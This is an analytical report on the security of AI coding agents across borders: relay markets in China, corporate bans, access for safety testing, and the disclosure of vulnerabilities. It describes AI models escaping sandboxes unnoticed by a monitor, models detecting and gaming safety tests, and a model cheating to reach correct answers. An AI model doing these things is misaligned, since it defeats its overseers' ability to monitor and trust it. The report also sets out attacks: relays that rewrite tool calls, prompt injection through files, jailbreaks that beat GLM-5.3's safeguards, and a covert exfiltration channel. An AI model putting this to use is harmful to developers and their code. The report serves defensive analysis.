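A reader of Ding's newsletter wrote that about a year earlier, Alibaba employees had described an internal platform where they could give Claude tasks in a cloud workspace, away from their own computers. When the ban became public, the reader asked what had happened to that platform. The employees replied that running Claude Code on the company's computer was much more convenient, and that the model was better than what they got in Qoder. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it doesn't show what most Alibaba developers did. But it describes a familiar failure, in which an employer provides a safer way to use a tool and employees avoid it because it is less convenient.

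How exposed the code is depends a lot on the route it takes. Code sent through an overseas subsidiary or a cloud account reaches a known host, even if the arrangement breaks Anthropic's ownership rule. With a personal subscription, the employer has no contract covering the code. With a relay, the code also goes to whoever runs the relay.

Anthropic's identity checks may have made relays more attractive. Since April 2026, the company has asked some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Developers who use a relay don't need an Anthropic account, so the relay's suppliers face these checks instead. Anthropic says it also works to disrupt relay networks.

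### What a relay can see and change

A relay has to decrypt each request to forward it under its own account, so it can read the code. It can also edit the request or the model's reply.

A relay that edits responses does more harm with an agent than with a chatbot. If a relay changes a tool call from "run the tests" to a command that installs malware, the client receives a valid instruction and carries it out with the developer's permissions. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) notes that no model provider enforces a cryptographic check between the client and the model that would expose the change. Such a check would stop tampering, but the relay could still read everything.

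A relay may also forward requests to another relay. The developer sees only the first one.

Qian reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that relays in China sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Some customers are companies that send internal work through the relays. The discount comes partly from sharing subscriptions, collecting free credits, and using stolen payment cards. Relays can also save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model, or earn more by selling records of their customers' sessions. For a coding agent, those records would include parts of the codebase and the developer's decisions about it, which makes them useful for training other models.

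Relay operators may sell these records systematically, but Qian acknowledges that this is unverified. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of Qian's article, says in one place that they do, then cautions that the support for this consists largely of interviews and circumstantial evidence. Datasets of Claude's outputs with no clear source circulate online, but they could have come from elsewhere.

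There is better evidence of theft and tampering. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays bought through online shops, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and 400 free ones from public communities. Their requests contained planted keys that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. Nine relays, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into tool calls; one was paid and eight were free. Planted Amazon cloud keys sent through 17 relays, all free according to Help Net Security, were later used, and one relay took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

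The rate of tampering among paid relays is very uncertain. One of the 28 tested was found tampering, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 18%, even if the sample was representative. Some tampering was designed to escape tests. One relay behaved normally for 50 requests before changing instructions, and another targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

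Liu and colleagues also showed how easily an unknown party can gain access to a company's code. They set up deliberately weak relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 network addresses, and other people began sending traffic through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens. The traffic included 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without human approval. The developers had no way to know that researchers ran the relays, and a criminal could have set up the same thing.

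*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 2.1% of relays tampered with responses, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time. The test also used simple, separate requests without an agent carrying out commands, which might not trigger an attack. It covered only services with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, so it left out much of the market that Chinese developers use.

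Four relays in that study also returned tool calls in the first round when the request had disabled them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. These relays may have inflated the count or added hidden text to the prompt. Hidden text would be worse for an agent's user, because the agent would be following text that neither the developer nor the supplier had written.

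A relay that swaps in a different model can send code to yet another company. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 model endpoints at three relays against the characteristic answers of the advertised OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models, and 11 failed. On a medical exam, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. A failed check can't identify the replacement with certainty, and a customer whose requests go to another model may not know which host has the code.

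It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code for academic papers, and individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of them. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

None of these studies could observe whether a relay stored source code, because a relay can save a copy and still return a correct answer. The closest evidence is the use of the planted keys, which shows that someone extracted secrets from the traffic and could also have copied the surrounding code.

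Before banning a foreign agent, a company with a direct contract for it should consider that some developers may turn to relays if the permitted tools are poor. The banned supplier may then still receive their code, and an unknown operator will receive it too. Alibaba had no such contract, and at least some Chinese developers were already using relays, so its ban could lower exposure even if only some of its developers complied.

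### Qoder's market share and the cost of switching

Ding cites a report by the market research firm IDC that gives Qoder, Alibaba's substitute for Claude Code, 47.6% of China's AI coding market. Ding could not find the full report's methodology and guesses that the figure comes from surveys of companies. If so, a company that had officially adopted Qoder would count toward that share even if many of its programmers still used Claude Code.

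That doubt is reasonable. Morgan had also written that programmers at the big Chinese companies rarely used their employers' own tools, and a survey of official purchases would have trouble counting any use of Claude. The 47.6% figure may accurately reflect what Chinese companies buy, but it doesn't measure how much code Qoder's users write with it.

How disruptive it is to switch tools depends mainly on how much worse the new one is. Qian told WIRED in mid-2026 that, according to analysis, Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones, with an obvious gap in coding. By that estimate, developers affected by Alibaba's July ban would be moving to tools roughly as good as the best American ones of the previous October to January. Wang's contacts were already relying on American agents at the end of that period, so tools of that quality were clearly useful, but developers who had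 since got used to better ones would still notice the loss.

To estimate roughly what the lag costs, suppose the best agent raises a developer's output by 30% and this benefit has been growing by 10 percentage points a year. A tool six to nine months behind would then provide 5 to 7.5 points less, or about 4% to 6% of the developer's total output. For the hypothetical company with 1,000 developers at $800 a day, that comes to $7.1 million to $10.6 million a year. Both assumptions are guesses, and a smaller productivity benefit or slower progress would reduce the cost.

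A national average also doesn't show differences between products. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* reports that Trae and ByteDance's coding model have done worse than models from two smaller Chinese companies, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot. A ByteDance developer who has to use Trae with ByteDance's own model may therefore lose more than one who can choose among Chinese models. The client matters as well as the model, and Microsoft's staff found that Copilot CLI lacked some features.

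Developers who switch also have to learn the new client, rewrite project instructions and rebuild connections to other tools. Most of this one-off work will be done within six months, but a gap in quality may remain.

### Whether forced use improves the substitute

The argument for accepting this drawback is that a tool improves when more people use it. Few programmers at Chinese companies used their employers' in-house agents. Morgan argued that banning Claude Code would lead thousands of experienced developers to start reporting problems with those agents and producing examples of real work. Amazon made a similar argument in its Kiro memo, telling engineers that it relied on their feedback to improve its products "aggressively".

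Cursor's additional training of Kimi K2.5 greatly raised the model's score on a test built from Cursor engineers' own sessions, so a company that can learn from realistic coding work has an advantage. A ban may also keep that training material cleaner. If Alibaba's developers write code only with Qoder, Alibaba can train on that code with less risk of including Claude's output, a problem that worried Meta.

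The results so far are mixed. Amazon allowed Claude Code and Codex after about half a year, following complaints from its engineers. It also said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, which could reflect a good product, the company's pressure to use it, or both. ByteDance told its staff to switch to Trae in 2025, but its coding tools still fell behind those of Moonshot and Zhipu, which have far fewer employees to provide feedback. Staff feedback can help a company fix an awkward client fairly quickly, but improving a weaker underlying model requires better training.

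Requiring developers to use a tool can also produce misleading feedback. If those who most dislike it quietly go back to a banned one, the company loses the reports it most needs. When complaints fall, it may conclude that the required tool has improved.

### How a company could tell whether exposure fell

A company that counts only copies of the banned client will probably overestimate how well the ban is working. It also needs to know how much code still leaves the company and who receives it.

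The balance can be written simply. Suppose every developer used one authorised supplier before the ban. Afterwards, a fraction f continue through relays that pass their requests to the same supplier, and everyone else moves to a tool the company hosts itself. If a relay is r times as likely as the supplier to misuse a given piece of code, exposure falls only if

f × (1 + r) < 1

The brackets include a 1 because the supplier still receives the relay users' code. If 10% of developers turn to relays, the ban backfires once a relay is more than nine times as risky as the supplier; at 2%, the threshold rises to 49 times. Nobody has measured r, but a company can estimate f and lower it by offering a better substitute.

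Several measurements would help, preferably from a few months before the ban as well as after it.

| Measurement | What a fall would suggest | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the banned client on company machines | Developers removed it | They may use it at home |
| Code sent to all outside model hosts | Less code is leaving | Requests that avoid the company's network and gateway are missing |
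| Connections to unfamiliar servers that resemble model traffic | Fewer people use relays | Relays can change their addresses |
| Alerts from monitored keys planted in repositories | Fewer outsiders are finding and using secrets | Someone may copy code without trying the keys |
| Anonymous reports of banned use | Hidden use has declined | Staff may not trust the anonymity |

The company should also measure the work. Another reader of Ding's newsletter suggested giving different tools the same coding task and comparing whether reviewers accept the change, how long the review takes, whether the developer used permitted access, and whether any data went where it shouldn't. A ban could look successful because reviewers accept changes quickly, even while developers use forbidden access or send data where it shouldn't go.

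Introducing the ban in some teams before others would make the comparison stronger, because a fall in traffic might otherwise only reflect a quiet month or a new client version that sends less data. Microsoft's cancellation of Claude Code licences in one large division could have provided such a test, with other divisions as the comparison group. But none of the companies in these cases has published before-and-after figures on where its developers' code goes.

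## Who can test which coding agents

Most companies can't test a foreign coding agent thoroughly before they decide whether to allow it. They rely on results from government institutes, security firms, research groups and the suppliers themselves. How much these evaluators can find out depends largely on their access.

### Three levels of access

An evaluator with an ordinary account can test an agent as customers receive it, including the supplier's safeguards. The evaluator can also take the client apart and record its network traffic, as outsiders did with Claude Code and Trae. But the supplier can read the test prompts, change the model between runs or close the account. OpenAI and Anthropic normally show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

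When a model's weights are published, evaluators can test a fixed copy, and another team can download the same file a year later and repeat the test. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal activity, for example to look for hidden triggers, without the developer's knowledge.

Some developers give chosen evaluators access to a model before its release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on this kind of access. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

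In one of the institute's experiments, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment like those companies use to contain coding agents. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

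In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for those solved by the best earlier model. A customer who sees only a summary of the reasoning could not run this test reliably, because the summary might omit steps the model had written out.

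An evaluator with privileged access needs the developer's permission and may have to keep some results confidential. UK AISI reported that a model it called DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but did not name the model's developer. The version later released to customers may also behave differently from the one the evaluators saw.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows how access to a model can limit the results. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, so they presumably used a hosted version. Because of the hosting setup, they ran only some of their usual tests. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. In that benchmark, ExploitBench, an agent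 tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

### What a model test leaves out

A test score depends on the client as well as the model. According to the model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai tested its model on ExploitBench inside Anthropic's Claude Code, version 2.1.207. Z.ai allowed up to 300 rounds of interaction and blocked most websites to stop the agent from cheating. The score applies to that setup, and a company using a different client might get a different result.

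Such a test also doesn't check what the client does with the user's data. An evaluator who graded the code Claude wrote, for example, would have had no reason to notice the hidden user check in Claude Code.

The host's conduct is even harder to test. When an evaluator runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines, DeepSeek's servers receive nothing, so the test can't show whether DeepSeek would keep a customer's code or pass it on. South Korea's data regulator learned where DeepSeek had sent users' prompts by investigating the company. A customer of a US host needs similar evidence, such as an independent audit or records it has a contractual right to inspect.

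### Who tests whom

The US centre CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026), but it published its main assessments of Chinese models under its old name. The table covers the foreign models that CAISI and five other bodies have tested.

| Evaluator | Foreign models tested | Access |
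|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | DeepSeek R1-0528 and V4 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking and K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Mostly models with published weights; probably a hosted version of K3 |
| UK AISI | American models including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra; Chinese models including GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 | Privileged access to some American models; no known privileged access to Chinese ones |
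| Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | The weights were public by then |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Closed American models, alongside Chinese ones | Probably the suppliers' ordinary interfaces, directly or through an intermediary |
| Concordia AI (Beijing) | American and European models, alongside Chinese ones | Probably ordinary interfaces and published weights |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None known under its own name | Its members run their own tests |

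UK AISI has the broadest access of the six. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers more than 30 advanced systems. In late 2024 the British and American institutes began testing American models together before release. Both have also tested Chinese models, but there is no public sign that a Chinese developer has given either institute a model before launch.

Chinese developers give early access to Chinese testers instead. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among those who tested GLM-5.3 with Z.ai. Z.ai then held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told reporters that this appeared to be the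 first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of institutions, including Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single testing centre. Foreign governments often treat it as China's counterpart to their own institutes, but it has no known equivalent of CAISI's series of reports on one country's models.

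### Chinese evaluators and the June directive

Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, and OpenAI has blocked requests to its API from there since July 2024. Neither company advertises an exception for safety researchers, so the terms exclude an institute in Shanghai even if it only wants to test a model. Both companies also prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, so even with access it would have to keep its test data out of their training.

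These terms have not stopped all testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested closed models from American companies for a July 2025 report on severe AI risks. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform that compares dozens of Chinese, American and European models. But a tester without an approved account can lose access during a study, and Anthropic's identity checks have made this more likely since April 2026. A tester who uses a reseller relay instead can't be sure which model produced the answers.

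The US directive of June 2026 legally cut off foreign testers, including UK AISI's British staff, as well as customers. The controls lasted 18 days. There is no public report that UK AISI had to abandon a test, and by late 2026 it was testing a pre-release Mythos 5.2, so any interruption was temporary. The order still showed that a supplier's promise of privileged access gives little protection if the supplier's own government blocks that access.

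### The joint testing exercises

Ten members, including the United States but not China, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, according to South Korea's AI safety institute (Korea AISI). The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested a Mistral model and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Participants found that translations were imperfect, graders disagreed and automatic scoring had limits.

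The third exercise tested agents. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China did not take part. The United States is not listed either, although the cybersecurity tests used software that CAISI wrote.

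One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks using only simulated tools, in English and in translations into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some requests were openly harmful. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction. In a third group, simply following the request could cause harm, for example by posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

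The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average (about 33% to 57%, depending on the language). The smaller open-weight model averaged 23% (about 14% to 35%). These pass rates reflect more than resistance to attack, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. Execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

Less capable agents can look safer on some tasks. Both models followed hidden instructions less often in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute concluded that this was probably because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

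Most differences between languages were also small compared with the uncertainty. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a pass rate near 50% is about eight percentage points, and each model ran only once in each language. The closed model passed about 15 more tasks in English (57.1%) than in Farsi (47.4%).

Grading added more uncertainty. People marked the results, and two other AI models marked them separately. The stronger AI grader disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the people, but for Mandarin both were stricter. A Chinese institute and a Western one could reach different conclusions about the same agent because they used different graders.

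The cybersecurity part came closer to the work of a coding agent. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open-weight models access to a command line and the Python programming language, and set them security puzzles from two public benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. Each model had ten attempts at each task. The evaluators then changed one setting at a time:

- The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, because both models found Cybench much harder.
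- Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference.
- Doubling the limit on the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, solved almost no additional tasks.
- Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered one model's average InterCode score by about 39%. The other model changed little.

On 57% of the InterCode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, even with identical settings. The other model did so on 49%. A country that ran each task once could easily rank two similar agents differently from a country that ran each one ten times.

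Some failures came from errors in the test setup. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. More capable agents might have worked around these problems, but an evaluator who published only the score would have attributed all the failures to the model.

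The participants did not name the models because they wanted to improve testing methods rather than rate products. A company choosing a coding agent can't use the scores to compare suppliers, but it can copy the methods.

### Where separate tests agree and conflict

GLM-5.3 is the best case for comparison because several organisations with different interests have tested it. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double the score of GLM-5.2, which UK AISI and CAISI had measured at 24%. On October 30, 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

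Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete attacks on its own. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also cites CAISI's September assessment, which rated the model above every other open-weight model for cyber capability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and supports tighter controls on Chinese labs, but the Japanese institute has no such commercial interest. The evaluators' agreement on capability is therefore convincing, even though they did not all use the same test.

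Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Both accounts could be accurate. Screening and monitoring normally run on the host's servers, so a person who downloads the weights may get only the protection that Z.ai trained into the model. CAISI noted about GLM-5.2 that anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards.

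Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones also differ. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models in overall capability (dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026)). UK AISI looked only at cyber tasks and found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

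The American government's estimate is the highest and the Chinese developer's is the lowest, which fits each side's interests. The differences could equally come from the choice of tasks, since a model can be further behind in one field than in another. One group would have to run the other's tests to separate the two explanations.

### National tests and shared tests

A government has good reasons to run its own tests. It may have secret information about how an adversary could use a model, and it is unlikely to trust a rival's assurances about the safety of the rival's own products. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy is widespread and hard to track, which makes waiting for someone else's results difficult.

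An institute's local knowledge can also affect what it finds. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an institute that tested the model only in English would have missed the difference.

Speed is another argument for national testing, but faster assessments can be less thorough. In a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation, the Center for a New American Security urges the US Commerce Department to assess the national security risks of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 after 31 days and that of GLM-5.3 after 34, counting from each model's launch. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days but covered much less. It did not test hijacking, which the proposed 72-hour assessment would have to include.

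National politics can also affect a national institute. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. This gives foreign readers more reason to want a second institute's results, though it does not make CAISI's measurements wrong.

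Shared tests make such checking easier and can expose errors like the wrong file name. They also help with problems that every evaluator faces, such as models noticing that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models almost never noticed this at first, but within a few months did so nearly as often as US models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, institutes in both countries will overestimate its safety.

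Cooperation is growing mainly among US allies. UK AISI announced agreements with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. China could run comparable tests without joining the network, because UK AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, and the benchmarks Cybench and InterCode are also public. Shanghai AI Laboratory could run these tests on GLM-5.3 with the network's settings and publish the records for others to check.

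### Whether bans divide testing

A ban on use divides safety testing only if it stops tests that would otherwise have taken place, and there is little evidence so far that this has happened. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation six months after bureaus of its own department barred DeepSeek from government devices. The waivers in the US defence act also cover research and testing.

Such bans are even less of an obstacle to testing when a model's weights are published. Within about two months of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, CAISI, Anthropic, Japan's institute and the security firm Irregular had all reported results. Irregular also tested whether the agent followed its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

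The timing also counts against the claim. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and the international network formed without China that November. The first government bans on DeepSeek came in January 2025, and Alibaba banned Claude Code 18 months later. These bans may reflect the same distrust as the earlier divisions, but they can't have caused them.

Bans can still reduce informal scrutiny. The user who exposed the hidden check in Claude Code was trying to restore a disabled feature, not evaluating safety. Such discoveries depend on how many skilled, curious people use a product. When Alibaba barred its engineers from Claude Code, it removed some potential inspectors who had strong reasons to look for hidden functions. Western companies that bar Trae lose the same chance to find problems in ByteDance's client.

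Alibaba's ban probably reduced scrutiny less than one would expect from the number of engineers affected, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from using its products. To report a flaw, an Alibaba engineer would have had to admit to unauthorised use. Supplier terms may therefore have done more than the ban to discourage Chinese users from publishing what they found.

| Division | Main cause | Would lifting bans on use end it? |
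|---|---|---|
| Chinese institutes do not get American models before release | Suppliers choose their testers | No |
| Chinese institutes can't officially use Claude or OpenAI's hosted models | Supplier terms | No |
| China is outside the international network | The network's membership since 2024 | No |
| Fewer users inspect foreign clients | Bans on use and supplier terms | Partly |

Officials in Beijing have discussed limiting foreign access to the weights of future Chinese models, which would hinder Western testing more than the present bans do. With only hosted access, Western institutes could still test how a model behaves, but they could not look inside it or keep a fixed copy, and the developer could see and limit every test. They would lose their best means of checking coding agents for hidden triggers.

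## Vulnerability reports, incident sharing and security standards across borders

When someone finds a flaw in a coding agent, the supplier has to fix it and distribute the fix to users. The international system for reporting flaws largely disregards where a product comes from. It works less well when people use a product where the supplier doesn't officially offer it, as with Claude Code in China, or when a law limits whom a researcher may tell.

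### How a flaw gets reported and repaired

Security teams in most countries identify software flaws by their numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the US non-profit MITRE runs with US government money. Several hundred organisations can assign the numbers, including Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

A 2025 flaw in Claude Code went through the usual disclosure process. The client's list of commands that it could run without asking the developer was too broad, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it read a file and send the contents over the network. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic, which fixed it in version 1.0.4. GitHub reserved a CVE number on August 12 and published the record four days later, according to the CVE Program's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized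 File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025).

The US National Vulnerability Database republishes CVE records and adds information such as severity scores. According to its entry for this flaw, clients with standard automatic updates had already received the fix, and Anthropic had forced everyone off versions older than 1.0.24. Most users were therefore protected without needing to read about the flaw.

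National bodies also pass such records on. Spain's cyber security institute, INCIBE, lists a more recent flaw in *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without asking permission. Because the site counts downloads, a hijacked agent could leak a secret by downloading chosen files from an attacker's repositories. For example, an attacker might prepare 160 repositories, one for each bit of a 20-character password, and have the agent download only from those whose bit is 1.

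A warning can also cross several borders. Check Point, an Israeli security company, found that a malicious project could make Claude Code run commands or leak the user's access keys. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, relayed the finding in *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026).

The CVE system can also record a disagreement. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* describes a way to run commands through Claude Code with a malicious file path and labels the record "Disputed". By contrast, readers of the Chinese ministry's alert about the hidden user check had to find Anthropic's reply in the press.

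### A system with too many reports

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the number of serious CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025.

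Repairs have not kept up with vulnerability reports. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in other people's open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. In April, NIST limited its own analysis of CVE records to flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in software the federal government uses or in certain critical software, according to *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. A flaw in a little-known foreign coding agent would probably still get a CVE number, but the agent's users might have to judge the severity themselves.

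US officials want AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE Program. A pilot scheme lets AI researchers assign a CVE number to a flaw they find in someone else's product. They must first contact the supplier. If the supplier cannot assign numbers itself, the researchers can publish after 72 hours unless another authority has already done so.

Anthropic gained the right to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products on July 28, 2026, 20 days after the Chinese alert (Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). Many large suppliers have this right, but it means that Anthropic normally decides first whether a reported behaviour in Claude Code is a vulnerability. A deliberate function like the hidden check would be a hard case, because the software was working as Anthropic intended. CNMO's report of the alert lists the affected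 versions but gives no CVE number.

Europe is building alternatives to the American-run CVE system for numbering software vulnerabilities. The need became obvious in April 2025, when the US government's contract with MITRE, which runs CVE, nearly lapsed. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, now appoints numbering authorities itself, most recently the company VulNow in July 2026, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). GCVE (2026), a separate numbering system run from Luxembourg, keeps one series of its identifiers aligned with CVE numbers, so Europe can reduce its dependence on the United States without giving the same flaw two unrelated numbers.

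### China's two-day rule

English reports often call China's NVDB the "National Vulnerability Database", which is also the American database's name. TechNews' *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026) gives the NVDB's full English name as the Common Network-product Vulnerability DataBase. The NVDB belongs to the industry ministry's platform for collecting reports of flaws.

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any flaw in them to a government platform within two days of learning of it. The EU introduced a narrower duty in September 2026 under its Cyber Resilience Act.

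| | CVE programme | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier report a flaw? | No | Yes | Only if attackers are exploiting it |
| Deadline | None | Two days | 24 hours for a first warning |
| Who hears before the fix? | Whoever the finder tells, usually the supplier | The industry ministry | ENISA and national response teams |
| May a researcher tell foreign organisations before publication? | Yes | Only the product's supplier | Yes |

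A researcher in Hangzhou could therefore report a Claude Code flaw to Anthropic but could not send the unpublished details to GitHub or a European response team.

The ministry has already penalized Alibaba over this rule. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast amount of software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

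Foreign critics worry that the Chinese state learns of flaws before users can protect themselves. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that reports to the ministry also reach organisations connected to China's main civilian intelligence agency. If so, an unfixed flaw in Alibaba's Qoder could be used to spy on its foreign users.

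US agencies also keep some flaws secret for intelligence purposes after an internal review, but US law doesn't generally make suppliers tell the government about every unfixed flaw. Security experts raised a similar objection to the EU's 24-hour rule when it was a draft, since a government database of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for thieves. The EU rule carries less of this risk because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows.

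### Who warns users the supplier does not have

Public posts carried the news of Claude Code's hidden check across the border faster than either official system did.

The Chinese ministry's advice to upgrade or uninstall was sound. The check was in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, while Anthropic fixed the Hugging Face flaw in 2.1.163. A developer who went back to 2.1.90 to avoid the check would have kept the flaw, and one who moved to 2.1.163 would still have had the check. Only a version later than 2.1.196 solved both problems. Developers needed both the Chinese alert and the CVE record to work this out, because CNMO's account of the alert mentions only the check.

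Anthropic's reply that people in China were not supposed to be using the product leaves open who should warn them. Automatic updates can reach a developer Anthropic doesn't count as a customer, if the client can connect to the update server, but not a company that keeps its staff on one version.

Anthropic can also write to account holders. CNMO reports that Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group had given employees business accounts through a Singapore entity, so Anthropic would have had an administrator to contact. But customers of a reseller relay have no account with Anthropic, and the relay's operator has little reason to tell them about a function that identifies relays.

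These users are also more likely to install an unofficial client, which may do more harm than the flaws in the official one. OSV's *MAL-2026-13209* (2026) describes a package called claude-cli, on the JavaScript registry npm, that hid a server's address in scrambled code. The analysis came from Amazon's security scanner, and the record is public.

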